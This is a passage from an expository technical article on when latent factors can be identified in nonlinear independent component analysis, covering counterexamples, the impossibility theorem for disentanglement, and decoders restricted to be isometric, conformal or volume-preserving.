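# Recovering latent factors by restricting the decoder: sparsity, independent mechanisms, conformal maps and related conditions

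## Why independence alone does not recover the factors

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers often model an observation, such as a photograph or a sound recording, as the result of a few hidden variables, called latent factors or sources. For a photograph of a ball, these might be the ball's position, its size and the direction of the light. The model is attractive because researchers might be able to run it backwards, recovering the sources from a large collection of unlabelled observations. They want the true sources rather than just any compact code because they expect a representation built on them to be easier to interpret and to hold up better when conditions change. Identifiability theory studies when the observations determine the sources uniquely.

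Its standard model is independent component analysis (ICA). There are n sources s = (s₁, …, sₙ), which vary independently of one another, so that their joint probability density is the product of n separate densities. A function f, the mixing function, turns them into an observation:

x = f(s)

Theorists usually assume that f is smooth and invertible, so that each observation comes from exactly one setting of the sources. A standard example, also used in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021), is a cocktail party where several people talk at once, every microphone records a blend of their voices, and the task is to recover the separate voices. Here f depends on the room's acoustics and on the positions of the people and microphones. Near a given setting of the sources, the mixing is described by the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives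 of f, which has one column per source. Column i, written ∂f/∂sᵢ, is the influence of source i. It gives the direction and rate at which the observation changes when sᵢ alone changes slightly.

The model is fitted from x alone, by training a decoder (a learned counterpart of f) and a distribution for the sources until together they reproduce the distribution of the data. Real data also contain noise, but most of the theory leaves it out. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) gives conditions on the noise under which the question reduces to the noiseless one. The main case is suitable additive noise with a fixed distribution.

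A decoder can fit the data perfectly without recovering the sources. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple example. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The frequency of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives the same distribution of data as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The model itself makes these two cases indistinguishable, so neither more tosses nor a better algorithm can separate them.

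A class of models is identifiable if any two models in it that produce the same data distribution agree up to stated, harmless ambiguities. Everyone accepts two such ambiguities in nonlinear ICA. The first is permutation, because the numbering of the sources is arbitrary. The second is element-wise reparametrisation, which is an invertible change of each source's own scale. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, then so are s₁³ and any function of s₂ alone, so independence cannot determine whether the "real" factor is the ball's radius or its volume. This is harmless for most purposes, but a learned source that mixes the ball's size with the direction of the light is a problem. The definition is also idealised, since it assumes infinite data and guarantees recovery of the true model only if that model belongs to the class.

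### Linear mixing

Suppose first that f is linear, so x = As for an invertible matrix A. We can always scale the sources to unit variance and remove the correlations from the data, which leaves only a rotation (possibly with a reflection) unknown in A. If the sources are Gaussian, the data cannot determine this rotation, because a cloud of independent, unit-variance Gaussian points is perfectly round and looks the same however it is rotated. Factor analysis, an older statistical method with Gaussian factors, has had this "factor rotation" problem for decades.

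Independent sources have this rotational symmetry only if they are Gaussian. If at most one source is Gaussian, the data determine A and the sources up to order, sign, scale and a constant shift. Comon's 1994 paper on ICA made this result well known, though Darmois and Skitovich had proved it in the 1950s. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives a modern proof in which only one of the two competing models has to meet the condition. He also shows that one cannot relax the condition, because with two standard Gaussian sources, any rotation of that pair is compatible with the data.

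Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof, under slightly stronger smoothness assumptions, that shows why Gaussian sources are the exception. Let U be the orthogonal matrix that takes the sources of one fitting model to those of another. The sources in each model are independent, so their joint log-density is a sum of functions of one variable each, and its mixed second derivatives are zero. This requires U D Uᵀ to be diagonal, where D is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the sources' log-densities. For a non-Gaussian source, the second derivative varies from point to point, so there is a point where the entries of D all differ. A matrix with distinct eigenvalues has unique eigenvectors, apart from order and sign, so U can only reorder the sources and flip their signs. For a Gaussian source, the second derivative is constant. If all the sources are Gaussian, D is a multiple of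 the identity at every point, and U D Uᵀ is diagonal for any rotation U.

### Two constructions that keep independence and lose the sources

The same approach does not work for a nonlinear f. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without a limit on the space of mixing functions there are always infinitely many solutions, and described how to build whole families of them.

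The older of the two standard counterexamples is the Darmois construction, from the early 1950s. It works directly on the observed variables. Take two of them, say the height and weight of adults. Replace each person's height by its percentile, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), which is uniform between 0 and 1. Then replace each person's weight by its percentile among people of exactly the same height:

y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

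This second percentile is uniform between 0 and 1 at every height, so y₁ and y₂ are independent. The same construction extends to more variables by ranking each one among cases that agree on all the earlier ones.

This procedure produces independent components without identifying the sources. The component y₁ is the observed height on a new scale, and at the cocktail party it would be a single microphone's recording rather than a voice. Starting with weight would give a different pair of independent components. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this an "absurd case", since any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence were the only criterion. The construction also works if one first scrambles the data with an invertible function. Knowing the distributions of the true sources doesn't help, because one can stretch each uniform component into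 any desired distribution. For the same reason, non-Gaussianity, which makes recovery possible in the linear case, doesn't help here. Finding independent components is also no evidence that the true sources were independent, because, as Gresele and colleagues note, the procedure produces such components even when the sources were dependent.

The other counterexample starts from the true sources and disguises them. A measure-preserving map is a transformation of the sources that leaves their distribution unchanged, and one can make such maps to order. Write F for the function that replaces each source by its percentile, Φ for the function that does the same to standard Gaussian variables, and R for a rotation. The map is

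a = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F

which one reads from right to left: turn each source into a percentile, turn the percentiles into Gaussian values, rotate, and go back by the same road.

Suppose two independent sources are uniform between 0 and 1, so that F changes nothing, and the rotation is by 45 degrees. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) in Gaussian values, since 90 per cent of a standard Gaussian lies below 1.28 and half lies below 0. The rotation takes this to (0.906, 0.906), which is about (0.82, 0.82) in percentiles. The centre (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. So if s₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while s₂ stays at 0.5, both new coordinates rise from 0.5 to about 0.82, and each depends on both sources. Yet over the whole population the new coordinates are still independent and uniform, because the rotation leaves the joint Gaussian distribution unchanged and the conversion back to percentiles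 treats each coordinate separately.

The linear theorem does not rule this out because it covers only linear models. Uniform sources fill a square, which looks different when rotated, so a linear model cannot conceal the rotation. A nonlinear function can first bend the square into the round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.

We complete the counterexample by replacing the decoder f with f ∘ a⁻¹. The new decoder produces at (0.82, 0.82) the observation that f produces at (0.9, 0.5), and likewise at every other point. The new model has the same source and data distributions as the true one, but its sources are wrong. Because the angle can be chosen freely, there is a continuum of such models.

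### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

Machine learning researchers studied the same problem under the name disentanglement. A representation is disentangled, roughly, if a change in one true factor changes only one of its coordinates. The leading methods for learning such a representation without labels were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE jointly trains an encoder, which turns each observation into a noisy code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the observation from that code. A penalty keeps the codes close to a fixed prior distribution. This prior is usually a set of independent Gaussians, which, as Hyvärinen and colleagues remark, adds the old factor-rotation problem to the nonlinear one.

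Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that if two or more sources have a joint density that factorises, then infinitely many invertible maps m of the source space to itself preserve the distribution and have all their partial derivatives non-zero almost everywhere. This means that every new source m(s)ᵢ depends on every old source sⱼ. The proof is the Gaussian detour of the previous pages, with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries.

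The same data x could therefore have come from either s or m(s). A method that uses only x returns the same representation in either case. If that representation is disentangled with respect to s, it is entangled with respect to m(s).

The theorem rules out a method that recovers independent factors from unlabelled observations for every generative process, but not one that succeeds on a narrower range of processes. The argument treats f ∘ m⁻¹ as being as legitimate a mixing function as f. If f is, say, the way a camera turns a scene into pixels, then f ∘ m⁻¹ may be a very odd function that we have good reason to exclude. Locatello and colleagues write that real processes may have structure to exploit, but that this requires assumptions on the model, to select certain solutions, and on the data, so that the selected solutions are the true ones. Their theorem covers only independent sources,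 although they expect it to extend further, and the Darmois construction already suggests that fixing any other distribution for the sources would not be enough to recover them.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven data sets. The random seed and training settings affected the disentanglement scores more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to identify the good models without using the true factors. We would expect these results if the training objective does not single out the right solution, but they don't test the theorem, because unreliable optimisation could produce similar variation in scores.

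### Comparing two models that fit equally well

*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) describes two ways around this problem. The first is to use more information about the sources, such as a time index or label that comes with each observation and shifts the sources' distribution. The second is to restrict the mixing function. Researchers have tried requiring it to preserve lengths, angles or volumes; to make the sources' influences on the observation orthogonal; to let each source affect only some of the observed coordinates; to keep groups of sources from interacting; or to be piecewise linear or analytic.

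Nearly all the resulting theorems share one pattern of proof. Suppose two models, with mixing functions f and f′, both satisfy the restriction and produce the same data distribution. Take a source vector s from one model, produce the observation f(s), and ask which source vector of the other model would have produced it. The answer is

h(s) = f′⁻¹(f(s))

and h is called the transition map. It has to satisfy two demands at once. It must carry the source distribution of one model into that of the other, and it must be compatible with the restriction, because f = f′ ∘ h and both f and f′ belong to the permitted class. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that nothing else matters: provided all the permitted functions are invertible on the same set of observations, the ambiguities of a model are exactly the maps that meet both demands.

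A proof of identifiability must therefore show that the only possible h are permutations and element-wise reparametrisations, and a single other possible h disproves it. With no restriction on f, every invertible h is compatible with the function class, so the rotated-Gaussian maps remain possible. If f is linear, h must be a matrix, and non-Gaussian sources then rule out every matrix that mixes them. For restrictions on derivatives, the chain rule turns a condition on the influences of the sources into an equation that h must satisfy at every point. The chain rule gives J_f(s) = J_f′(h(s)) · J_h(s), where J is the Jacobian.

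A unique solution can still be the wrong one, however, as another of Xi and Bloem-Reddy's examples shows. Let f be triangular and monotonic, so that the first observed coordinate depends on s₁ alone, the second on s₁ and s₂, and so on, with each coordinate increasing in its newest source. If the distribution of the sources is fixed in advance, the data determine f completely, without even a permutation ambiguity, and functions of this kind can fit any distribution with full support. But the unique solution is essentially the Darmois construction, and it changes with the order of the observed coordinates. It is the true solution only if the sources were actually mixed in that triangular way. A restriction has to exclude the false solutions and also hold for the process that generated the data, and no identifiability theorem can establish the latter.

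### Scoring recovery in experiments

To test a theorem, researchers simulate sources, mix them, train a model on the mixtures and compare the learned sources with the true ones. The model is often a VAE, or a normalising flow (an invertible neural network) when they need to compute the exact likelihood of each data point. They usually measure success by the mean correlation coefficient. They correlate every true source with every learned one, find the one-to-one pairing with the strongest absolute correlations, and average these, so the best possible score is 1. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the score doesn't change if the learned sources are reordered, flipped in sign or rescaled linearly. The rank-based (Spearman) version is also unaffected by any monotonic rescaling, which is closer to the ambiguity that is unavoidable in nonlinear ICA.

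A middling score is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems. In the 45-degree example, each true source correlates with each false one at about 0.69 in absolute value, by either kind of correlation, so a solution that blends the two sources as evenly as possible still scores 0.69. High scores can also mislead if the true factors are correlated with each other. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built artificial encoders with controlled degrees of mixing and found that, when the factors were strongly correlated, encoders that had not separated them scored as high as 0.97. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) contains the same warning for factors that cause one another. Joshi and colleagues also show that codes made of pure noise score above zero, by roughly √(2 log m / n) for m codes and n samples. For a thousand codes, that is about 0.12 with a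 thousand samples and 0.37 with a hundred.

When the true factors are unknown, researchers sometimes compute the score between two training runs with different random seeds, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes. This measures whether the method reaches the same answer each time. Well-trained triangular models of the kind just described would agree almost perfectly across runs, whatever the true sources were.

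## Decoders that preserve lengths, angles or volumes

A smooth mixing function maps each small patch of source space to a small patch of the surface on which the observations lie. It may stretch the patch, skew it or change its volume, and a geometric restriction forbids some or all of these distortions. Map-makers also choose which distortions to avoid when they flatten the globe. Mercator's projection preserves angles but exaggerates Greenland's area, an equal-area projection preserves areas but distorts shapes, and no flat map preserves all distances.

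All these conditions concern the matrix JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the mixing function. For n sources, JᵀJ is an n × n matrix containing the inner products of the sources' influences. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one influence, and each off-diagonal entry is zero exactly when the two corresponding influences are at right angles.

A local isometry is a map with JᵀJ = I at every point. Its influences are orthogonal and of unit length, so it preserves lengths, and therefore angles and volumes. A conformal map has JᵀJ = λ(s)I, where λ(s) > 0 may vary from point to point. It can enlarge or shrink a small patch but keeps its shape, and therefore all angles. A volume-preserving map only has to satisfy det(JᵀJ) = 1, so it may double lengths in one direction if it halves them in another.

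We can compare the strength of these conditions by counting the equations each imposes on J at a single point. With ten sources, the symmetric matrix JᵀJ has 55 distinct entries, of which 10 are squared lengths and 45 are inner products. A local isometry fixes all 55, and a conformal map fixes them up to one common scale. Maps whose influences are orthogonal but may differ in length fix only the 45 inner products, and volume preservation fixes a single combination of the entries.

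| Restriction on the mixing function | Condition on JᵀJ | Equations for n sources | Equations for n = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local isometry | the identity | n(n + 1)/2 | 55 |
| Conformal map | a multiple of the identity | n(n + 1)/2 − 1 | 54 |
| Orthogonal influences of any length | diagonal | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 |
| Volume-preserving map | determinant 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting the equations at one point is a useful guide to what the whole map can look like, though it does not settle the question. With ten sources and ten observed coordinates, f consists of ten unknown functions. Conformality imposes 54 equations on their derivatives, and volume preservation imposes one. Buchholz and colleagues relate this difference to rigidity theory, which studies when a condition on a map's derivatives restricts its overall shape. They compare a length-preserving map to a rigid solid, which can only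 be shifted and turned, and a volume-preserving map to an incompressible fluid, which can also be stirred.

### Length-preserving decoders

Suppose that two local isometries f and f′ fit the same data. The chain rule for the transition map h gives J_f = J_f′J_h, and therefore

J_fᵀJ_f = J_hᵀ(J_f′ᵀJ_f′)J_h

The left-hand side and the bracketed product are both the identity, so J_hᵀJ_h = I. The transition map is therefore also a local isometry, but between spaces of the same dimension n.

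Such a map can only be a rotation (possibly with a reflection) followed by a shift. Let hᵢ be column i of J_h, and let T(k, i, j) be the inner product of ∂hᵢ/∂sₖ with hⱼ. Swapping k and i leaves T unchanged, because hᵢ is the derivative of h with respect to sᵢ and the order of differentiation does not matter. Swapping i and j changes the sign of T, because the inner product of hᵢ and hⱼ is constant. If we alternate these swaps, three times each, the indices return to their original order with the sign reversed, so T equals −T and must be zero. Since the n columns hⱼ span the whole space, every ∂hᵢ/∂sₖ is zero and J_h is a constant matrix R.

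The transition map is then h(s) = Rs + b, so the nonlinear problem reduces to a linear one. If the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the theorem for linear ICA rules out every R that mixes them. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) gives the result in this form and notes that no scale ambiguity remains, since rescaling a source would change the length of its influence. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) likewise describes how geometry leaves one constant rotation undetermined and non-Gaussianity removes this ambiguity. The range of the sources must also be connected, because otherwise each separate piece could have its own rotation.

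*When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) turned this argument into a method by combining two existing algorithms. The first, Hessian eigenmaps (Donoho and Grimes, 2003), finds each data point's nearest neighbours and fits a flat patch to them by principal component analysis. From these patches it builds a matrix that measures how strongly any function on the data surface curves. If the mixing function is a local isometry, the only functions that do not curve are the constants and the linear functions of the sources. The algorithm therefore takes the n + 1 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, discards the constant one and uses the other n as codes, which match the sources up to a linear map.

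FastICA, a standard algorithm for linear ICA, then finds that linear map by searching for the projections of the codes that are furthest from Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that this works because a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, more Gaussian than the variables themselves.

With unlimited data, the combination provably recovers the sources up to permutation and element-wise reparametrisation. The true mixing function only needs to become a local isometry after a separate reparametrisation of each source and a linear map, provided that the reparametrised sources are sufficiently non-Gaussian. For example, if the sources are the logarithm of an object's horizontal position and the exponential of its vertical position, the theorem still applies as long as the mixing function is a local isometry when written as a function of the positions themselves.

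Horan and colleagues first tested the method on 3,000 images of a white square at random positions on a black background. Moving the square sideways changes pixels along its left and right edges, and moving it up or down changes pixels along its top and bottom edges. The two influences are therefore almost exactly orthogonal, and each has the same length wherever the square is. The method recovered both of the square's coordinates.

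For a harder test, they made eight sets of realistic images with StyleGAN2, an image-generating network. For each set, they sampled positions uniformly along two directions in the network's internal space that change something recognisable, such as the pose and fur colour of a cat. On one set of cat images, the method reached a mean correlation coefficient of 0.97, compared with 0.39 for an autoencoder designed to favour low-dimensional codes. The method separated the factors in all eight sets, while the standard autoencoders did no better than principal component analysis. It took about seven seconds per set, whereas training an autoencoder took over an hour.

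Isometry held only roughly even where the method succeeded, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumption. Among nearby pairs of cat images, the correlation between distances in image space and distances in code space was 0.68, compared with 0.12 for the autoencoder. But the tests favoured the method in other ways. The researchers chose the factors themselves, sampled them independently, and used 3,000 images to cover only two dimensions. They also did not tune the competing autoencoders exhaustively. They warn that sampling noise can mislead methods of this type when data are sparser, and that data sets with millions of images may need special approximations.

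The method has no decoder and cannot encode new images. Horan and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder whose encoder had to reproduce the codes already found and whose decoder had to rebuild the images from those codes. The autoencoder separated the factors almost perfectly on all the image sets, but it needed more training than an ordinary autoencoder to reconstruct the images equally well.

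### Angle-preserving decoders with more than two sources

A local isometry can only produce a surface that is intrinsically flat, like a rolled-up sheet of paper. Gauss proved that even a small piece of a sphere is not flat in this sense. Conformal maps allow the scale to vary, so they can cover a piece of a sphere.

The chain-rule calculation carries over. If f and f′ are both conformal, J_hᵀJ_h is a multiple of the identity, so the transition map h is conformal as well. Its scale may vary from point to point, which means that the inner products of its columns are no longer constant and the argument for a constant rotation fails. For more than two sources, a theorem that Joseph Liouville published in 1850 takes its place. On a connected region, every conformal map from n-dimensional space to itself has the form

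h(s) = b + αA(s − a)/|s − a|^ε

where a and b are fixed points, α is a number, A is an orthogonal matrix and ε is either 0 or 2. For ε = 0 the map shifts, rotates and uniformly rescales the whole space. For ε = 2 it also performs an inversion, which exchanges points near a with points far away. With a = b = 0, α = 1 and A = I, the inversion sends (2, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). For ten sources, a and b contribute 10 numbers each, α one and A 45, so 66 numbers determine the entire map.

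Liouville's theorem reduces the identifiability question to whether an inversion can turn one set of independent sources into another. Buchholz and colleagues prove that it cannot. If the sources have a bounded range, they fill a box with sides parallel to the axes because they are independent, and the sources of the competing model must fill such a box too. But an inversion turns a flat face into part of a sphere unless the plane of that face passes through the centre a. A bounded box has faces whose planes do not pass through a, so the inversion cannot map it to another box.

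This leaves sources that range over a whole line or over a half-line starting at the centre. As in the linear case, the proof uses the fact that the mixed second derivatives of a log-density are zero when the variables are independent. For an inversion, this condition implies first that A is a permutation with possible sign changes, and then that the density of each source is a power of x times a Gaussian factor. The sources of the other model must also be independent, which removes the Gaussian factor and leaves a pure power of x. No power of x has a finite integral from zero to infinity, so no probability distribution meets all the requirements.

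Once the inversion is ruled out, h is linear, so the theorem for linear ICA applies. For more than two sources, the data therefore determine a conformal model up to the order and signs of the sources, a shift, and one shared scale factor. The theorem assumes that the sources are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and each has a positive, twice differentiable density on some interval. The last condition excludes only pathological distributions.

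Requiring all sources to share a single scale is unnatural if one source is an angle and another a brightness. Buchholz and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to mixing functions that first reparametrise each source separately and then apply a conformal map. The sources are identifiable up to permutation and element-wise reparametrisation. Reparametrisation can make a source of any distribution Gaussian, so requiring non-Gaussian sources no longer helps. The extended theorem instead assumes that no conformal map could produce the observed data from independent sources of which two or more are Gaussian.

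### The case of two sources

Liouville's theorem fails in the plane because conformality imposes only two equations on two unknown functions when there are two sources, compared with five equations on three functions when there are three. The conformal maps of the plane (apart from reflections) are the differentiable functions of a complex variable with non-zero derivative, such as z² away from zero. By the Riemann mapping theorem, such a map exists between any two regions without holes, provided neither is the whole plane. Two rectangles of different proportions are therefore conformally equivalent, so conformality alone does not force the transition map to be linear.

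In 1999 Hyvarinen and Pajunen showed that two sources are identifiable up to a rotation if the mixing function's value at one point is known. They also stated, without proof, that the rotation is recoverable for typical distributions. In 2022 Buchholz and colleagues removed the need for a known point and proved full identifiability for two sources on bounded intervals, provided their densities lie between two positive bounds.

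Their proof concentrates on the corners of the rectangles. Suppose h takes the rectangle of one model's sources to that of the other's. The source densities p and q are then related by

p(s) = q(h(s)) · |h′(s)|²

where h′ is the complex derivative. Since both densities have positive upper and lower bounds, |h′| must have them too. An explicit formula for conformal maps from a disc to a polygon, the Schwarz–Christoffel formula, shows that this is possible only if h takes corners to corners. Elsewhere the bend that makes or removes a corner would send the derivative to infinity or to zero. Once the corners match, the formulas for the two rectangles agree except for constants, so h(z) = Az + B. Both rectangles have sides parallel to the axes, which leaves only quarter-turns as possible rotations, and these merely exchange sources or change their signs.

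This argument uses the source distribution to restrict the possible conformal maps, as Liouville's theorem does in higher dimensions. Buchholz and colleagues also cover the case where both sources range over the whole line. They expect the result to hold for other distributions but have not proved it.

### Why conformal decoders can still be flexible

Liouville's theorem only concerns maps between spaces of equal dimension, so 66 numbers are not enough to determine a conformal decoder that maps ten sources to an image. Buchholz and colleagues point out that conformal maps into a space of higher dimension form a rich class. For example, a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so a decoder with ten sources consists of 3,072 functions, and conformality still imposes only 54 equations on their derivatives.

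The transition map stays rigid because it takes n-dimensional source vectors to n-dimensional source vectors, without involving the high-dimensional space. For example, a sheet of graph paper can bend into many shapes without stretching, but once its shape is fixed, any other grid of unit squares on the surface differs from the printed one only by a slide, a turn or a flip. Two decoders that fit the same data must produce the same surface, so the data determine its shape and leave only the choice of grid open.

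The assumption therefore restricts which surfaces the data may lie on. With two sources, it excludes almost nothing locally, because every smooth surface has conformal coordinates near each of its points. With more sources, it is a real restriction even locally, and whether natural images satisfy it has to be tested empirically.

### Volume preservation alone

Volume preservation is an attractive condition in practice, since engineers can build it into a normalising flow exactly. It does not identify the sources, and two sources distributed uniformly over the unit square are enough to show this. Take the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), and turn every point around it by an angle that depends on its distance r from the centre:

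θ(r) = 180° × (1 − 4r²)² for r below 0.5, and no rotation beyond that

The point (0.7, 0.5) turns by 127 degrees to about (0.38, 0.66), and the point (0.9, 0.5) turns by 23 degrees to about (0.87, 0.66). So as s₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, with s₂ fixed, the first new coordinate falls from 0.5 to 0.38 and then rises to 0.87, and the second also changes. Yet each thin ring around the centre only rotates, so no area changes. The points still fill the square evenly, so the new coordinates are still independent and uniform.

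If f preserves volume, then so does f combined with the inverse of this swirl, and both models fit the data. For uniform sources, the restriction excludes no measure-preserving map, because a map leaves a constant density unchanged exactly when it preserves volume. The 45-degree construction that makes unrestricted nonlinear ICA unidentifiable therefore also satisfies the volume restriction.

Other distributions require a motion that preserves both volume and density. With two sources, each point can move along a contour line of the density, which keeps the density constant. If its speed is proportional to the slope of the density, the motion also preserves area. Buchholz and colleagues prove more generally that for any twice differentiable source density with bounded gradient, and any volume-preserving f, a continuous family of other volume-preserving maps produces the same data distribution.

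Knowing the source distribution is not enough to determine a volume-preserving decoder. We can work out a few of the decoder's values, since the most probable source vector must map to the point where the observations are densest, but knowing such values would not determine the whole decoder. Buchholz and colleagues show that in more than two dimensions, a volume-preserving map can send any finite set of points to any other set of the same size, provided that all the points are different.

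### What labels add

Now suppose each observation has a label, such as the digit in a handwritten image, and the sources are independent within each class. The label changes the sources' distribution but not the mixing function, so a false transition map has to be consistent with every class at once. Earlier theorems of this type allow any smooth mixing function but need 2n + 1 classes for n Gaussian sources. The ten classes of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, would therefore be enough for only four sources.

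Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Volume-Preserving Transformations*, argued that two classes are enough to recover the latent factors if the mixing function preserves volume. They were inspired by Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe, who reported in 2020 that volume preservation helps normalising flows separate factors. The flow that Sorrenson and colleagues used, the General Incompressible-flow Network (GIN), has a Jacobian determinant of one by construction.

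Yang and colleagues assume that the mixing function and the learned inverse both preserve volume, and that the learned codes are independent Gaussians within each of two classes. Each code has the same mean in both classes, but the ratio between its standard deviations in the two classes is different for every code. Their theorem is that the codes then equal the true sources up to permutation and element-wise reparametrisation. If the true sources are also Gaussian within each class, the reparametrisation is linear.

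The ratios must differ because two codes with the same ratio could be rescaled to make their joint distribution round in both classes, and any rotation would then be undetectable. When the ratios differ, a distribution that is round in one class is an ellipse in the other, and the axes can be identified from the ellipse.

With three or more sources, however, the theorem is false as stated. Let three independent Gaussian sources have mean zero and variances 1, 1 and 1 in the first class, and 1, ½ and ⅓ in the second. The density in the first class depends only on Q₁, and the density in the second only on Q₂, where

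Q₁ = s₁² + s₂² + s₃²

Q₂ = s₁² + 2s₂² + 3s₃²

Now let every point of source space drift for a fixed time with velocity

(s₂s₃, −2s₁s₃, s₁s₂)

Differentiating Q₁ and Q₂ along the drift shows that neither changes. The drift also preserves volume, because no component of the velocity depends on its own coordinate. Both class distributions are therefore unchanged. But each new source depends on all three old ones, so the sources are not recovered even though every condition of the theorem holds.

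The proof errs by setting both the codes at an arbitrary point and their class means to zero, because shifting the codes can achieve only one of these. Each additional class helps, since it adds another density that a drift must leave unchanged. But for Gaussian sources with a common mean, such a drift exists whenever there are fewer classes than sources.

Yang and colleagues' experiments do not depend on the theorem, but their results are hard to interpret. On artificial data with two sources, GIN reached a mean correlation coefficient of 1.000 with two classes. It also scored 0.999 with a single class, where the sources are not identifiable, and 1.000 when the ratios were equal or the mixing function did not preserve volume. Something other than the stated conditions must have favoured the right solution. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause was training on small random batches. The score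 fell noticeably, to 0.94, only when the samples from the two classes did not overlap.

Labels made more of a difference on synthetic images of triangles, whose four sources were rotation, width, height and grey level. GIN scored 0.79 with one class and 0.86 with either two or nine. A VAE that uses labels but does not preserve volume scored 0.66 with either two or nine classes, so volume preservation seems to be a useful bias for this kind of image. When trained on the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, GIN found codes that appeared to control rotation, thickness and the bend of each stroke, but these codes could not be scored because the true sources are unknown.

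### Using an observed source as the label

*Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) uses volume preservation to recover the remaining sources when some are already known. For instance, a camera may film a robot arm, and the angle of one joint may be easy to read from the picture. Fixing that angle can make the movements of the joints on either side of it independent, so the angle could serve as a label for recovering the rest.

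Standard proofs do not allow the label to affect the mixing. They subtract the log-densities of an observation under two labels. Each log-density contains a term with the determinant of the mixing function's Jacobian, and these terms cancel because the label does not affect the mixing. A joint angle changes the image directly, so the two determinants may differ. If the mixing function preserves volume, both determinants have absolute value one, so the terms are zero and no longer need to cancel.

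Kim and colleagues then prove recovery for groups of sources that are independent of one another once the observed source is known. They recover each group only up to an invertible transformation within it, so they do not separate the sources inside a group. The theorem requires at least twice as many values of the observed source as there are groups, and the first and second derivatives of the log-densities must vary across these values in linearly independent ways. This is a much stronger requirement than having two classes, though a continuous quantity such as an angle can take many values.

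Using every observed source as a label can do harm, because fixing an observed source makes two hidden sources dependent if they jointly cause it. Kim and colleagues assume that the causal graph is known and search it for the set of labels that splits the hidden sources into the most groups. With GIN as the encoder, their method matched or outperformed plain GIN and a label-based VAE on images of a pendulum and of water flowing from a container. They acknowledge that exact volume preservation is a strict assumption about the mixing function.

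### Training a decoder to be conformal

Unlike volume preservation, conformality is difficult to build into a neural network that maps a few codes to many pixels. The alternative is to penalise departures from it during training. Couéraud, Sunkara and Schütte (2025), in *Assessing local deformation and computing scalar curvature with nonlinear conformal regularization*, add such a penalty to the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. With R = JᵀJ for the decoder's Jacobian and n codes, the penalty is

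(n/2) · E[Tr(R²)/(Tr R)²] − ½

where Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and E is the average over the codes. The penalty is zero exactly when the eigenvalues of R are all equal at each point, which is the definition of a conformal map. Take two codes with orthogonal influences. If the squared lengths are 4 and 1, the penalty is 17/25 − 1/2 = 0.18. If they are both 4 or both 1, it is zero, so the decoder may choose a different scale at every point. That scale is Tr R divided by n, and it shows where the decoder stretches the space of codes most.

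Computing the full Jacobian at every training step would be slow, so Couéraud and colleagues estimate the traces from random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1. The average of |Jv|² equals Tr R, and the average of |JᵀJv|² equals Tr(R²). Standard software computes Jv and JᵀJv without constructing J.

They tested the conformal penalty on the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and on photographs of celebrities reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They measured the condition number of the Jacobian, which is the ratio of the strongest to the weakest stretching at a point and equals 1 for a conformal map. On the Swiss roll, the conformal penalty lowered the average from 2.33 to 2.05, and a penalty for local isometry did slightly better, at 1.99. On the photographs, the conformal penalty lowered the average from 1.91 to 1.74, while the isometry penalty raised it to 2.06.

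These improvements are modest and come from single training runs, and the decoders were still some way from conformal. Training did not find an exactly length-preserving decoder for the Swiss roll, although one exists. The identifiability theorems for conformal maps assume that the condition holds exactly, so they do not establish how much error in the sources such a shortfall would cause. The experiments do not address this either, since Couéraud and colleagues used only two codes and did not compare them with known factors. The theorems also require the codes to be independent, which the penalty does not encourage.

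## Orthogonal influences: independent mechanism analysis

The influences of a conformal map are orthogonal and, at each point, equally long. Dropping the condition on length gives a much larger class of mixing functions. One source may then change the observation strongly and another weakly, as long as they change it in perpendicular directions. Gresele and colleagues drew on research on cause and effect to propose this restriction in 2021, and called it independent mechanism analysis (IMA).

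### From causal mechanisms to the mixing function

The principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that the process generating a system's variables consists of autonomous modules that neither inform nor influence one another. For example, the altitudes of a country's towns and the physical law by which air cools with altitude have separate origins, so knowing one should tell us nothing about the other. This independence is not statistical, since a physical law is not a random variable. One formal version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so researchers must use substitutes.

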